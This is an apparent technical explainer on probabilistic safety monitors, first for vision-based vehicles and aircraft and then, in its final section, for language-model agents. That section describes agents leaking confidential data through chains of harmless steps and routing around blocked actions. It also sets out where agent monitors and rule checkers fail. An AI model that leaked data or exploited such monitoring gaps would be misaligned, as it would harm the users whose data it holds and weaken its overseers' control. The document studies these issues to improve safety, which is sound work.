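Some model errors cannot be detected from the readings. Suppose that a car slides off from a dry stretch with probability 0.3, while a car on ice returns to dry road with probability 9/14, stays on ice with probability 1/4 and slides off with probability 3/28. After "dry, icy", the next reading is dry with probability 0.7 · 9/14 = 0.45, as in the original model. Later readings match in the same way, so the two models produce every trace with the same probability. But the risk of "dry, icy" is 0.3 in the changed model and 0.1 in the original.

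No monitor that reads only this sensor can distinguish the two roads, however long it runs. Detecting such an error requires another source of information. For example, an inspector could occasionally check where a random sample of cars has ended up, and a second monitor could bet on those results.

### Responding to an alarm from the second monitor

An alarm from the second monitor means that the safety proof is no longer supported, but the system may not be in immediate danger. In one of the simulations with an invalid barrier, a disturbance triggered the alarm in 47 per cent of runs, although no run became unsafe. After such an alarm, however, the operator can no longer assume that the system is safe just because the safety monitor has not raised its own alarm. The system should switch to a fallback that does not depend on the same model, or at least run under tighter limits with a person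 in charge. If other vehicles or robots use the same model, the operator should check them too.

The operator should not simply reset the wealth to 1, because every reset allows another false alarm with probability up to δ. If an airline network resets the monitor at each of a million landings a year, even δ = 0.01 permits 10,000 false alarms. Carrying the wealth over from one landing to the next avoids this. A stricter δ also reduces false alarms, and going from 0.01 to 0.0001 only doubles the typical time to an alarm if the wealth grows at a constant rate.

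Engineers then have to find out what changed. They should first check for a faulty sensor, which can look like a change in the system, and then compare the recorded transitions with the model's probabilities. The records that triggered the alarm tend to exaggerate the change, because the monitor stopped when the evidence was unusually strong. Engineers should therefore estimate the new probabilities at least partly from data collected after the alarm. If those data confirm a 0.3 chance of sliding off from a dry stretch, synthesis with the same threshold of 0.25 produces a monitor that raises an alarm at every icy reading.

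## Systems with learned perception or control

In the examples so far, a few known probabilities describe the sensor, and a person or a simple rule steers. In self-driving cars and autonomous aircraft, neural networks often interpret the sensor data and steer. A network's behaviour comes from training rather than a written design, so engineers can't look up its error rates in a specification. According to the survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), traditional safety monitors check the system's decisions but often don't check its estimate of the state.

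Engineers can include a neural network in the model without analysing its internals. If the network is a sensor, they measure how often it makes each error. If it is a controller, they can leave its decisions unspecified in the model.

### A neural network as a sensor

An HMM needs only the probability of each reading in each state. Engineers estimate these probabilities for a network by collecting labelled images for every state and counting the network's answers in a table called a confusion matrix.

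Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, did this for TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps a plane on the centreline of a taxiway. TaxiNet estimates the plane's distance from the centreline and its heading from a camera image. The researchers sorted the distances into five ranges and the headings into three, then counted the answers for 11,108 images. These are the results for the heading:

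| True heading | Images | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 0.675 | 0.304 | 0.021 |
| Left | 2,101 | 0.043 | 0.957 | 0 |
| Right | 1,972 | 0.377 | 0.107 | 0.516 |

The model checker PRISM used these probabilities and a simple model of the controller and the plane's movement to calculate the probability that the plane leaves the taxiway or turns more than 35 degrees from the taxiway's direction.

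The published probabilities show how such a failure can happen. Suppose the plane starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead. TaxiNet's output often wrongly indicates that the plane is pointing left, so the controller steers right with probability 0.27. The plane is now to the right of the centreline and pointing right. The controller then steers right again with probability 0.037, and the plane turns too far. The chance of this happening in the first two steps is about 1 per cent.

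The size of the confusion matrix does not depend on the size of the network, so the method also works for networks that no verifier could analyse. PRISM took less than 0.1 seconds for a horizon of 30 steps. Confidence intervals that account for the limited number of images took much longer, and the researchers could not compute them within two hours for horizons longer than four steps.

The matrix also shows how accuracy varies with the plane's position, which an average would hide. TaxiNet put the plane in the correct distance range for 84 per cent of images taken on the centreline, but for only 25 per cent of those taken far to the left, where a mistake is most dangerous. It did not report a plane on the right for any of the 398 far-left images, so the model gives this error a probability of zero. By the 3/n rule, the true probability could be as high as 0.8 per cent. A monitor that used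 the zero in its filtering would rule out the plane's true position after a single such error.

### A neural network as a controller

Engineers need no data about a neural controller if they leave its decisions as open choices in a Markov decision process (MDP). The monitor then assumes the worst decision at every step. Its guarantee still holds if someone retrains the network, as long as the model includes every action the network can take.

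This approach leads to more alarms. Suppose a network chooses the car's speed on the icy road, and the monitor looks one step ahead. After "dry, icy", the risk is 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.25 = 0.325 if the network drives slowly and 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.55 if it drives fast. With a threshold of 0.4, the monitor has to raise an alarm, even if this particular network always drives slowly.

If a monitor receives the network's next command before it takes effect, the guarantee needs worst-case assumptions only about later commands. The lookup table of Cleaveland and colleagues works this way, since it takes the next command as an input. Engineers could also measure how often the network drives fast, but the guarantee would then depend on that measurement.

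Some networks turn camera images directly into steering commands. Engineers can treat such a network as a controller, but the monitor then needs observations from another source.

### Errors that come in runs

An HMM assumes that the sensor's errors at different times are independent given the states. This is often false for cameras, because whatever hides an object in one frame usually hides it in the next.

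Suppose two detectors each miss an object in 10 per cent of frames. If the first detector's misses are independent, the probability that it misses the object in five given consecutive frames is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. If the second has a 0.9 probability of missing again after each miss, the probability is 0.1 · 0.9⁴, or about 0.066, roughly 6,500 times higher. A test that counts only the share of missed frames would give both detectors the same score.

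*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped car. Its software keeps tracking the stopped car until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. With the figures above, the probability of 14 misses in a row is 10⁻¹⁴ if misses are independent and 0.025 if they tend to repeat.

Simulations in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) also suggest that the length of the periods without a detection affects collisions much more than the average detection rate does. Cars following another vehicle avoided more collisions as the detection rate rose, but only up to about 75 per cent. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) points out that standard tracking methods nevertheless assume that missed detections are independent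 of one another.

This mistake also distorts the monitor's estimate of risk. Suppose there is an even chance that a parked vehicle is on the runway, and the detector never reports a vehicle that isn't there. After five frames without a detection, a model with independent misses gives a probability of 1 in 100,000 that the vehicle is there. If each miss is followed by another with probability 0.9, the correct figure is 6 per cent. With an alarm threshold of 1 per cent, a monitor proved correct for the independent model would fail to raise an alarm when it should.

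### Adding the cause to the model

The remedy is to include the cause of the errors in the state. In the example, the cause might be glare from a low sun, so the new model has two versions of every state, one with glare and one without. The detector always misses the vehicle when there is glare and always finds it otherwise. If glare lasts from one frame to the next with probability 0.9 and begins after a clear frame with probability 1/90, it is present 10 per cent of the time. The model then produces the long gaps described above.

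The monitor can infer glare without observing it directly. If runway markings that should be visible also disappear, filtering raises the probability of glare, and an empty image is no longer good evidence of an empty runway.

Each cause of this kind doubles the number of states, so ten of them make the model 1,024 times larger. Engineers also need labelled images for each condition and an estimate of how often it begins and ends.

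Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, split the TaxiNet images by lighting and found that the network estimated the heading correctly in 91 per cent of bright images but only 54 per cent of dark ones. The errors in dark images were also lopsided. When the plane was on the centreline and pointing straight ahead, TaxiNet classified 499 images correctly and 621 as pointing left.

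The researchers then calculated the worst-case probability that the plane strays too far from the centreline during two stretches of 20 steps each. They assumed at least a 90 per cent chance that it starts in the centre, pointing straight ahead.

| Lighting in the two stretches | Worst-case probability of straying too far |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
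| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| One model for all images | 0.307 |

The last row uses a single confusion matrix, as if the lighting changed at random at every step. This overstates the danger tenfold on a bright day and understates it by almost half in the dark.

Watson and colleagues can still bound the total risk if nobody knows in what order the conditions will occur. Suppose the plane strays with probability at most ε in each stretch, whatever the lighting, and each stretch without an error leaves it in a position from which the same bound applies. The probability of straying within k stretches is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, which is 9.6 per cent for ε = 0.01 and ten stretches.

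Other researchers make similar corrections. *The missing link* (2021), a safety case for automated driving, bounds the rate of dangerous error sequences separately for each condition, because conditions such as rain can change how errors in single frames combine. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) makes its detection bound more conservative to allow for correlated errors, and reserves part of the permitted risk for situations where detection does not work at all. None of these methods protects against an unforeseen cause of error unless the reserve happens to be large enough.

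### Learning when to trust the network

Engineers can also run simulations to learn when a neural network is safe to use. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions for which they designed it, such as daylight, dry weather and a maximum speed. This list is often incomplete for a neural network, because its designers do not know everything that affects the network.

Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, describe how to learn a monitor for these conditions with VerifAI, an open-source toolkit. They use TaxiNet as their example:

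1. Describe the possible situations as a probabilistic program. In the example, the time is between 6 am and 6 pm, it rains in a third of the runs, and the plane starts up to 8 metres from the centreline and up to 30 degrees off course.
2. Simulate the whole system in many of these situations, and check each run against a safety rule. For example, the plane must not be more than 2.5 metres from the centreline for more than ten steps.
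3. Keep only the data that the monitor will be able to observe reliably in operation, such as the weather and the time of day.
4. Cut the runs into short windows, and label each one according to whether a violation follows soon afterwards.
5. Train a monitor to predict the label from the window.

The researchers suggest leaving the camera images and TaxiNet's output out of step 3, because whatever misleads the network could also mislead a monitor that relies on them. The windows matter because a small patch of skid marks may cause only a brief error, while a long one can cause the plane to leave the runway.

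This approach judges the network by whether the plane stays safe, so harmless errors don't trigger an alarm. Some of the learning algorithms also guarantee that, with high probability, the monitor is wrong in only a small share of cases. But that share is measured over the situations the program generates, so the guarantee doesn't cover a snowy taxiway if the program never produces snow.

Two later papers extend the idea. *Mining Specifications for Predictive Safety Monitoring* (Nesterini, Bartocci and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn logical formulas that predict violations, which makes the alarms easier to explain. *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy* (Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for a car with several neural controllers, one of which may be better in rain and another at night. The monitor learns which controller is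 safest in the current conditions and switches to a fail-safe if none can be trusted. In two simulated driving scenarios, this was safer and performed better than methods that ignored the conditions.

Their guarantee limits the monitor's regret, which is how much more often the controller it chooses violates the safety rule than the best available controller would, in the worst conditions. It assumes that a logistic regression model correctly relates the conditions to the probability of a violation. Low regret doesn't imply safety, because a monitor that chooses the best available controller has zero regret even if that controller fails on a fifth of rainy drives.

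### Monitors for unfamiliar images and unusual activations

Many researchers in machine learning instead look for signs of trouble in the network's inputs or internal values. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, compared three kinds of monitor on a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing:

- The operating-condition monitor checks whether the plane's position and tilt, as measured by other sensors, lie within the range planned for landings.
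- The unfamiliar-input monitor measures four properties of each image, such as its brightness, and rejects the image if any of them is extreme compared with the training images.
- The activation monitor records the values in the network's last layer when it finds a runway correctly, and draws boxes around them. It later rejects any detection whose values fall outside the boxes.

The researchers used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. The table shows the results as percentages of all images, except for the last column, which is calculated from the others.

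| Monitor | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar inputs | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Activations | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors removed about half of the wrong answers, but they also rejected 41 per cent of all images. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have cut the wrong answers from 20.2 to 12.0 per cent. An answer that passed all three monitors was only slightly more likely to be correct than an unchecked answer. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors still reject too many correct answers for safety-critical use.

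When images were corrupted with the mildest level of random noise, the network still classified 68 per cent of them correctly, but the unfamiliar-input monitor rejected nearly all the images. With the strongest noise, the network misclassified 82 per cent of the images. The activation monitor detected only 6 per cent of these errors, because a network can misclassify an image while its activations look normal.

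Engineers can verify that a rule-based monitor checks the operating conditions correctly, but this proves nothing about the network's accuracy within those conditions. Conformal prediction could limit how often the other two monitors reject ordinary images, but not how often the network is wrong about the images they accept. Engineers can only estimate that error rate from labelled images, and the estimate holds only for similar images.

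These monitors are more useful as an additional sensor than as a safety monitor on their own. Păsăreanu and colleagues extracted rules from TaxiNet that link certain internal values to large errors. About 82 per cent of the images passed this check, and heading accuracy on those images rose from 70 to 76 per cent. Replacing the original confusion matrix with one for the accepted images cuts the chance of turning too far in the first two steps from about 1 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

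If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and it aborts after a set number of failures in a row. The analysis treats these failures as independent. With a limit of five, the chance of an abort at any step would then be about 1 in 5,400. If each failure were instead followed by another with probability 0.9, the chance would be 12 per cent.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* similarly recommends that a perception component report an unknown or degraded status when its assumptions fail. In an HMM, "unknown" can be one more reading with its own probability in each state.

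### What has to follow an alarm

An alarm prevents harm only if the fallback works and has enough time to act. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, an unverified high-performance controller normally runs the system. A decision module monitors the system and can switch to a simpler, verified controller. It must switch while the simpler controller can still bring the system to safety from every state it might enter before the next decision.

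A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 4 seconds and 40 metres to stop. If the monitor needs half a second of images to reach enough confidence and the brakes take another half-second to respond, the car travels a further 20 metres, so the monitor has to work for obstacles at least 60 metres away. Torfah and colleagues note that designers usually base the prediction horizon on the time the contingency plan needs, which is about five seconds here.

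The fallback should not depend on whatever caused the alarm. If glare has blinded the camera, a backup controller that steers with the same camera won't help. Designers also have to decide what counts as safe. A plane in the air has to keep flying. A car can stop, but stopping in a motorway lane creates a new danger. Even a successful fallback may leave the task unfinished, as happened when the betting monitor stopped the robot arm.

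Needless switching between controllers is also dangerous. If the risk alternates between 0.24 and 0.26, a monitor with a single threshold of 0.25 changes controllers at every step, and the system may become unstable even if each controller is safe on its own. Designers can avoid this by switching back from the fallback only after the risk has stayed below a lower limit, such as 0.15, for several seconds. Before switching back, they should also check that the system is in a state from which the fallback could take over again.

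Shielding intervenes more gently, blocking individual dangerous actions and otherwise leaving the network in control. A model checker first computes the risk of every action in every state, and the shield then permits only actions whose risk is low enough. The tutorial *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes shields in the form of Mealy machines, finite automata that produce an output at each step.

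On the icy road, a shield could block any speed that gives the car more than a 30 per cent chance of sliding off at the next step, which would stop the network from driving fast on ice. The worst-case risk after "dry, icy" would fall from 0.55 to 0.325, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.4 would no longer have to raise an alarm. A shield can thus remove much of the worst-case risk added by leaving the network's decisions open. However, Luque-Cerpa and colleagues point out that shielding typically requires a model of the system's dynamics and a conservative model of its environment.

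### What aviation and automotive guidance asks for

*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) explains why regulators are interested in monitors. It is hard to show at design time that a learned component is safe, so engineers surround it with monitors and simpler controllers that detect and limit its dangerous behaviour.

In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency has published guidance on machine learning that relies on operational design domains. According to Dario and colleagues, safety authorities recommend that the training data represent the operational design domain and stress the need to detect inputs unlike it. The industry standard ASTM F3269 describes an arrangement similar to Simplex. An aircraft may use a complex function that engineers cannot fully assure, provided that a monitor, a switch and a recovery function keep the aircraft within safe limits.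 Engineers must assure these simpler parts to the level that the hazard requires, but the standard does not require them to derive the monitor from a probabilistic model.

The widely used SAE classification for cars distinguishes systems that rely on a human to take over from more automated ones that must reach a "minimal risk condition" by themselves. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond to a takeover request before the car begins to stop. At 20 metres per second, the car covers 200 metres in that time. A monitor that predicts only five seconds ahead therefore warns too late for a person to take over, and the car needs a faster automatic fallback for sudden dangers.

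### An error budget

Harm can occur in three ways. The assumptions behind the model may fail. If they hold, harm may still come without a timely alarm, or the alarm may come in time but the fallback may fail. Since every case of harm involves at least one of these events,

P(harm) ≤ P(assumptions fail) + P(harm without a timely alarm) + P(fallback fails).

This bound holds even if the events are correlated. The table applies it to a landing system, using invented but plausible numbers per million landings.

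| | Assumptions fail | Harm without a timely alarm | Fallback fails | Bound on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested monitor | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 1,200 |
| Proved monitor | 1,000 | 1 | 100 | 1,101 |
| Tested monitor, better sensor model | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Proved monitor, better sensor model | 100 | 1 | 100 | 201 |

If the assumptions fail once in 1,000 landings, a proof that cuts the second number from 100 to 1 lowers the total bound by only 8 per cent. Modelling the sensor's errors better, for example by including glare, lowers the bound by 75 per cent. After that improvement, the same proof lowers the bound by a third.

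Even a monitor proved correct may not bring the second number down to one in a million, because it still permits accidents at risks below its threshold. Reaching that level requires a very low threshold, which causes more alarms. More alarms raise the third number, because the fallback can fail whether or not the alarm was needed. If 10 per cent of landings trigger a go-around and one go-around in 1,000 goes wrong, the third number is 100 per million landings, as in the table. Four times as many alarms would raise it to 400, and the proved monitor would then have a worse bound than the tested one.

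The bound is pessimistic because many failed assumptions cause no harm. A monitor that checks the model in deployment can also limit how long a lasting error goes unnoticed. But engineers still need evidence of how often the assumptions fail, which a proof about the model cannot provide. By the 3/n rule, they would need to check the assumptions in about 3,000 representative landings and find no failures to show that the assumptions fail in at most one landing in 1,000.

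## Language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, such as running code, opening a web page or sending an email, and reads each result before choosing the next action. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's behaviour and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it works as intended. According to the primer, many monitoring techniques are new, and researchers poorly understand how well they work and where they fail.

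A monitor proved correct for a mathematical model of an agent would at least have known limits. To build one, engineers need a list of the agent's states, the probabilities of moving between them, and a definition of harm precise enough to compute with.

### From a growing history to a short list of states

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes an agent as an MDP whose states are whole interaction histories and whose actions are sequences of text. This is accurate, but it doesn't help engineers estimate the probability of moving from one state to another. Every step lengthens the history, so an agent never visits the same state twice in a run, and there are no repeated transitions to count.

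This problem does not arise if the agent has no memory. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that gives a language model only the current state of a small simulated environment and records the action it picks. Doing this for every reachable state turns the environment's MDP into a Markov chain, and the model checker Storm then computes the exact probability of failure. Querying the language model takes most of the running time.

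Agents that write code or browse need their history, so researchers group the histories into a few abstract states. This is still rare. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing agent safety, and only one used a probabilistic model.

### A Markov chain for household tasks

That study is *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), which first appeared under the name Pro2Guard. Their example is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The method has four steps:

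1. An expert chooses yes-or-no questions that matter for the rule. Here they are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. A state is a list of answers, so three questions give at most eight states.
2. The engineers record runs of the agent and count the moves between states. They add 1 to the count of every move that is physically possible, so that a move missing from the recordings doesn't get probability zero.
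3. The model checker PRISM computes, for each state, the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state.
4. At run time, the monitor looks up this probability and intervenes if it is below a threshold θ. It either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

The monitor can also check rules with deadlines, such as "stop within ten seconds of a yellow light", by combining the Markov chain with a small automaton that counts down.

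Wang and colleagues tested the method on simulated household tasks, with GPT-4o-mini as the language model and 30 recorded runs per task:

| Response to an alarm | Threshold θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
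| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevents nearly all unsafe runs but also most of the useful work. Warning the agent instead is a much better compromise. However, the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the probabilities, because it doesn't include an agent that only gets a reminder of the safety rule at every step.

The researchers also tested the monitor on Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. At a threshold of θ = 0.7, the monitor gave its longest warning, 38.7 seconds before a collision, but it also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. At θ = 0.3 it raised no false alarms, but in three of the seven dangerous scenarios the warning came less than a second ahead.

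### What the ProbGuard guarantee covers

With enough recorded runs, the method's finite-sample guarantee is that the computed probability of staying safe is within 0.1 of the true one, with 95 per cent confidence. This margin is loose for a threshold of 0.9, since a computed value of 0.9 could mean a true value as low as 0.8, which is twice the permitted risk.

For the household tasks, the guarantee requires between 530 and about 100,000 runs. Wang and colleagues used 30, and they present the results as evidence of practical usefulness, not as certified. Adding 1 to each count doesn't make up for having too few runs. If the agent has left a state 30 times and never moved to the unsafe one of its four possible next states, the estimated probability of that move is 1/34, or about 3 per cent. By the 3/n rule, the true value could be as high as 10 per cent.

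More runs wouldn't correct a bad choice of states. The three questions about the stove don't record whether someone has just asked the robot to fetch a parcel from the porch. The chain therefore gives the same risk before and after that request, even though the request makes the robot much more likely to leave. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't cover such errors.

### Predicting data leaks

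*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) applies a similar method to office agents. An agent may read a confidential file, write a summary and email it to a client. Each step looks harmless, but together they may leak data.

The state records the most sensitive data the agent has accessed so far, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. This gives 5 · 4 · 3 = 60 states, which twelve rules sort into five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. The first two components can never decrease, so the state carries some of the agent's history. Even so, a statistical test rejected the assumption that the next risk level depends only on the current one.

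The researchers recorded 357 runs of an agent based on Claude Sonnet and estimated a separate Markov chain for each type of task:

| Type of task | Runs | Runs with a violation | Risk of a violation within five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 | 85% from "mild", 97% from "elevated" |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 56–67% |
| System administration | 90 | 4 | under 5% |
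| Code debugging | 67 | 2 | under 5% |

A single chain for all tasks would put the risk from "mild" at 46 per cent, which is far too low for communication tasks and far too high for debugging. As with glare for a camera, the remedy is to add the type of task to the model.

On 72 test runs, the monitor predicted 94.7 per cent of the violations, on average 3.7 steps ahead, and raised an alarm on 11.8 per cent of the safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately detected 52.6 per cent of the violations and raised an alarm on 38.2 per cent of the safe runs. But the Markov chain may have contributed little to the monitor's results. Over all 357 runs, a rule that raises an alarm on every communication or data-handling task, regardless of what the agent does, would catch 180 of the 186 violations (97 per cent) and raise an alarm on 20 of the 171 safe runs (12 per cent).

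Dhodapkar and Pishori also report that every agent would eventually commit a violation if it ran unsupervised forever. This follows from their model, which has no state for a finished task. These agents stopped after at most 25 steps, so only the risk over a limited number of steps is informative.

### Why fixed probabilities suit these agents badly

A chain learned from recorded runs describes one version of an agent in one setting. Developers often replace the underlying language model or change its instructions, and the old counts may then be wrong. Confidence intervals don't correct for this, because they only account for having limited data about the old version. Dhodapkar and Pishori found similar violation rates with a smaller model, Claude Haiku, which is slight evidence that the task matters more than the model, but they had only 19 runs.

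An agent's behaviour also depends on what it reads. A sentence on a web page or in a user's request can make a rare action nearly certain without changing the abstract state. In ProbGuard, the monitor's own warnings also change the prompt to make the agent behave differently. After a warning, the chain learned before deployment may no longer describe the agent.

A betting-based test of the model could detect a lasting change, but it needs repeated evidence, so it may not detect a problem before a single email leaks a whole database.

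Engineers can avoid this by leaving the agent's decisions unspecified in an MDP, as they can for a neural controller. The guarantee then holds after every update and for every prompt, but the monitor raises alarms constantly. Suppose an agent can read a customer database and send emails. Within two steps it could read the data and send them to a stranger, so the worst-case risk is 1 before it has done anything. A monitor with a two-step horizon therefore raises an alarm at the start of every task, whatever its threshold.

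### Blocking listed actions

Rule checkers such as AgentSpec avoid this problem by waiting for the agent to propose an action. The checker then works out what state the action would lead to and blocks it if a rule forbids that state. It looks only one step ahead and doesn't assume which action the agent will choose, so it needs no probabilities and its guarantee doesn't depend on how the agent usually behaves. If the rules are right and the checker tracks the state correctly, the agent can't break a listed rule.

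A rule against collisions is little use once a collision is unavoidable, which is Wang and colleagues' main argument for predicting risk. They report that ProbGuard used 12 per cent fewer tokens than AgentSpec, but not how often agents under AgentSpec acted unsafely, so the comparison doesn't show which approach is safer.

Blocking single actions doesn't ensure that an agent completes its task safely either. Dantas and colleagues describe an experiment in which a checker blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions. In most settings, agents still completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is one study of one kind of agent, and according to the review, further research could produce very different figures.

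### Probabilities for the tools instead of the agent

Rule checkers also need definite facts, such as whether a file contains personal data, but often only a fallible classifier is available. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) therefore assigns probabilities to the data and tools but not to the agent. The monitor observes the agent's past actions and its next proposed action, so it doesn't have to predict what the agent will do.

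In their example, an agent removes sensitive data from file A, merges the result with file B and tries to email it to an outside company. A classifier gives a probability of 0.9 that A is sensitive and 0.2 that B is. The redaction tool fails with probability 0.1. If these events were independent, the probability of a leak would be

0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 · 0.2 = 0.272, where 0.09 = 0.9 · 0.1.

But the tool may fail on the kind of data that A contains, so the chance that A is sensitive and the redaction fails could be as high as 0.1. In the worst case, this also never happens when B is sensitive, so the probability of a leak is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A monitor that blocks actions with a risk of 0.3 or more would stop the email only if it used this worst-case calculation.

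Finding the exact worst-case risk takes exponentially long in general, so the researchers compute an upper bound instead. Computing the bound took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average for short sequences of shell commands and tool calls. The monitor blocked every action whose true worst-case risk was too high and very few others. Sampling that assumed independence missed up to 40 per cent of the actions it should have blocked. The researchers generated the input probabilities at random, so these results show that the calculation is accurate, but not that it would predict real leaks.

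The bound also gets weaker as a task goes on. If an agent merges 20 files, each with a 5 per cent chance of being sensitive, the worst-case probability that the result is sensitive is 20 · 0.05 = 1, compared with 0.64 if the files are independent. The monitor would then block the email whatever its threshold. Engineers must also describe in advance how each command passes sensitive data on. Solko-Breslin and colleagues point out that nobody can do this for the scripts that agents typically write and run themselves. Writing and running such scripts is most of a coding agent's work.

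### Defining harm

The condition "the stove is on, the robot is elsewhere and ten minutes have passed" is precise enough to compute with, but "the agent leaked confidential data" is harder to define precisely. Dhodapkar and Pishori count a violation whenever an agent has accessed sensitive data and then does something irreversible over the network. Their classifier doesn't check an email's contents, so an agent that removed every customer's name before sending it still counts as having leaked the data. Nobody has a general formal definition of harms such as misleading a user or writing subtly insecure code.

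Language models can translate written requirements into formal ones, but not yet reliably. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, only 25 to 34 per cent of translations into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, had the right meaning. A verifier given a wrong translation may produce a valid proof of the wrong property.

A specification also has to include what the agent must be able to do. Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, writes this as

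L_min ⊆ L_system ⊆ L_max,

where L_system is the set of behaviours the system can produce, L_min contains those it must be capable of, and L_max those it is allowed. Without L_min, an agent that refuses every task would satisfy the specification.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) makes the most ambitious proposal, which would extend model-based proofs to advanced AI in general. It calls for AI systems with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three ingredients: a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification in that model. Monitor synthesis has the same structure on a small scale, with an HMM as the world model, a pair of risk thresholds as the specification, and a tool such as ToVer as the verifier.

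The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding work in this direction through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. According to ARIA's *Funded projects* page, the programme aims to show that fleets of AI agents can model and verify critical software and physical systems. It is open to applications for cybersecurity work. Its active theory projects include one on certifying AI agents, led by Alessandro Abate at Oxford, and one on supermartingale certificates, led by Mirco Giacobbe at Birmingham. Several other theory projects have closed, including one on learning-theoretic AI safety. Cybersecurity seems a sensible place to start, because source code already describes much of what a program does, whereas no comparable description exists for a city.

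That is also the main objection to the wider proposal. An agent with internet access can affect people, markets and other software, and no model covers all of these. Even for smaller systems, Kurečka and colleagues call the reliance on a formal model the key bottleneck of formal methods. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* adds that in open environments, the link between what sensors measure and the symbols in a model is often incomplete.

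Supporters can reply that the model doesn't have to be complete. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* requires the model to cover only the effects that matter to the specification, in as much detail as the application needs. If a coding agent works on a computer with no network connection, engineers can prove a good deal about what leaves that computer without modelling the internet. This argument is convincing for narrow uses, but people want general agents largely because they can act outside such limits.

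The proposal also recommends that the model overestimate what could happen, where feasible. This keeps the guarantee valid but brings back the constant alarms, because an agent modeled as capable of anything always appears close to disaster.

Engineers could also learn the model from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn world models that a verifier can analyse, and cites research in which the learned model's error can be measured. However, *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, cautions that accurate predictions don't establish safety. A model can predict 99.9 per cent of steps correctly and still be wrong about the rare step on which an agent deletes a database. Errors can also enter through the agent's observations, its memory or the way it carries out a plan.

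### What cheaper proofs leave open

Writing proofs used to be a third obstacle because it took experts years. AI systems can now write many of them, and a small, trusted program can check a proof no matter who or what wrote it. This could make verification easy enough to repeat after every update, or even while the system runs.

Gopinath proposes a design for the second option. Each component of a system has a condition that must always hold and a rule for permitted changes. Before a joint change takes effect, every component involved must agree to it, and a component above them checks their combined obligations. Gopinath used the proof assistant Lean to prove that the system meets its overall specification if every component keeps to its own rules and the connecting checks are sound. The next step would be to have copies of Lean check such proofs during operation. This is still a proposal,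 and someone would have to prove that the running software and its effects on the world match the mathematical model.

Suppose several agents pay a company's invoices, and a budget component must approve each payment. A proof could guarantee that total spending never exceeds the limit. It wouldn't show that an invoice is genuine unless the proof's model included how fake invoices arise. It also wouldn't show that the limit is sensible. Gopinath leaves the choice of such limits to people and institutions.

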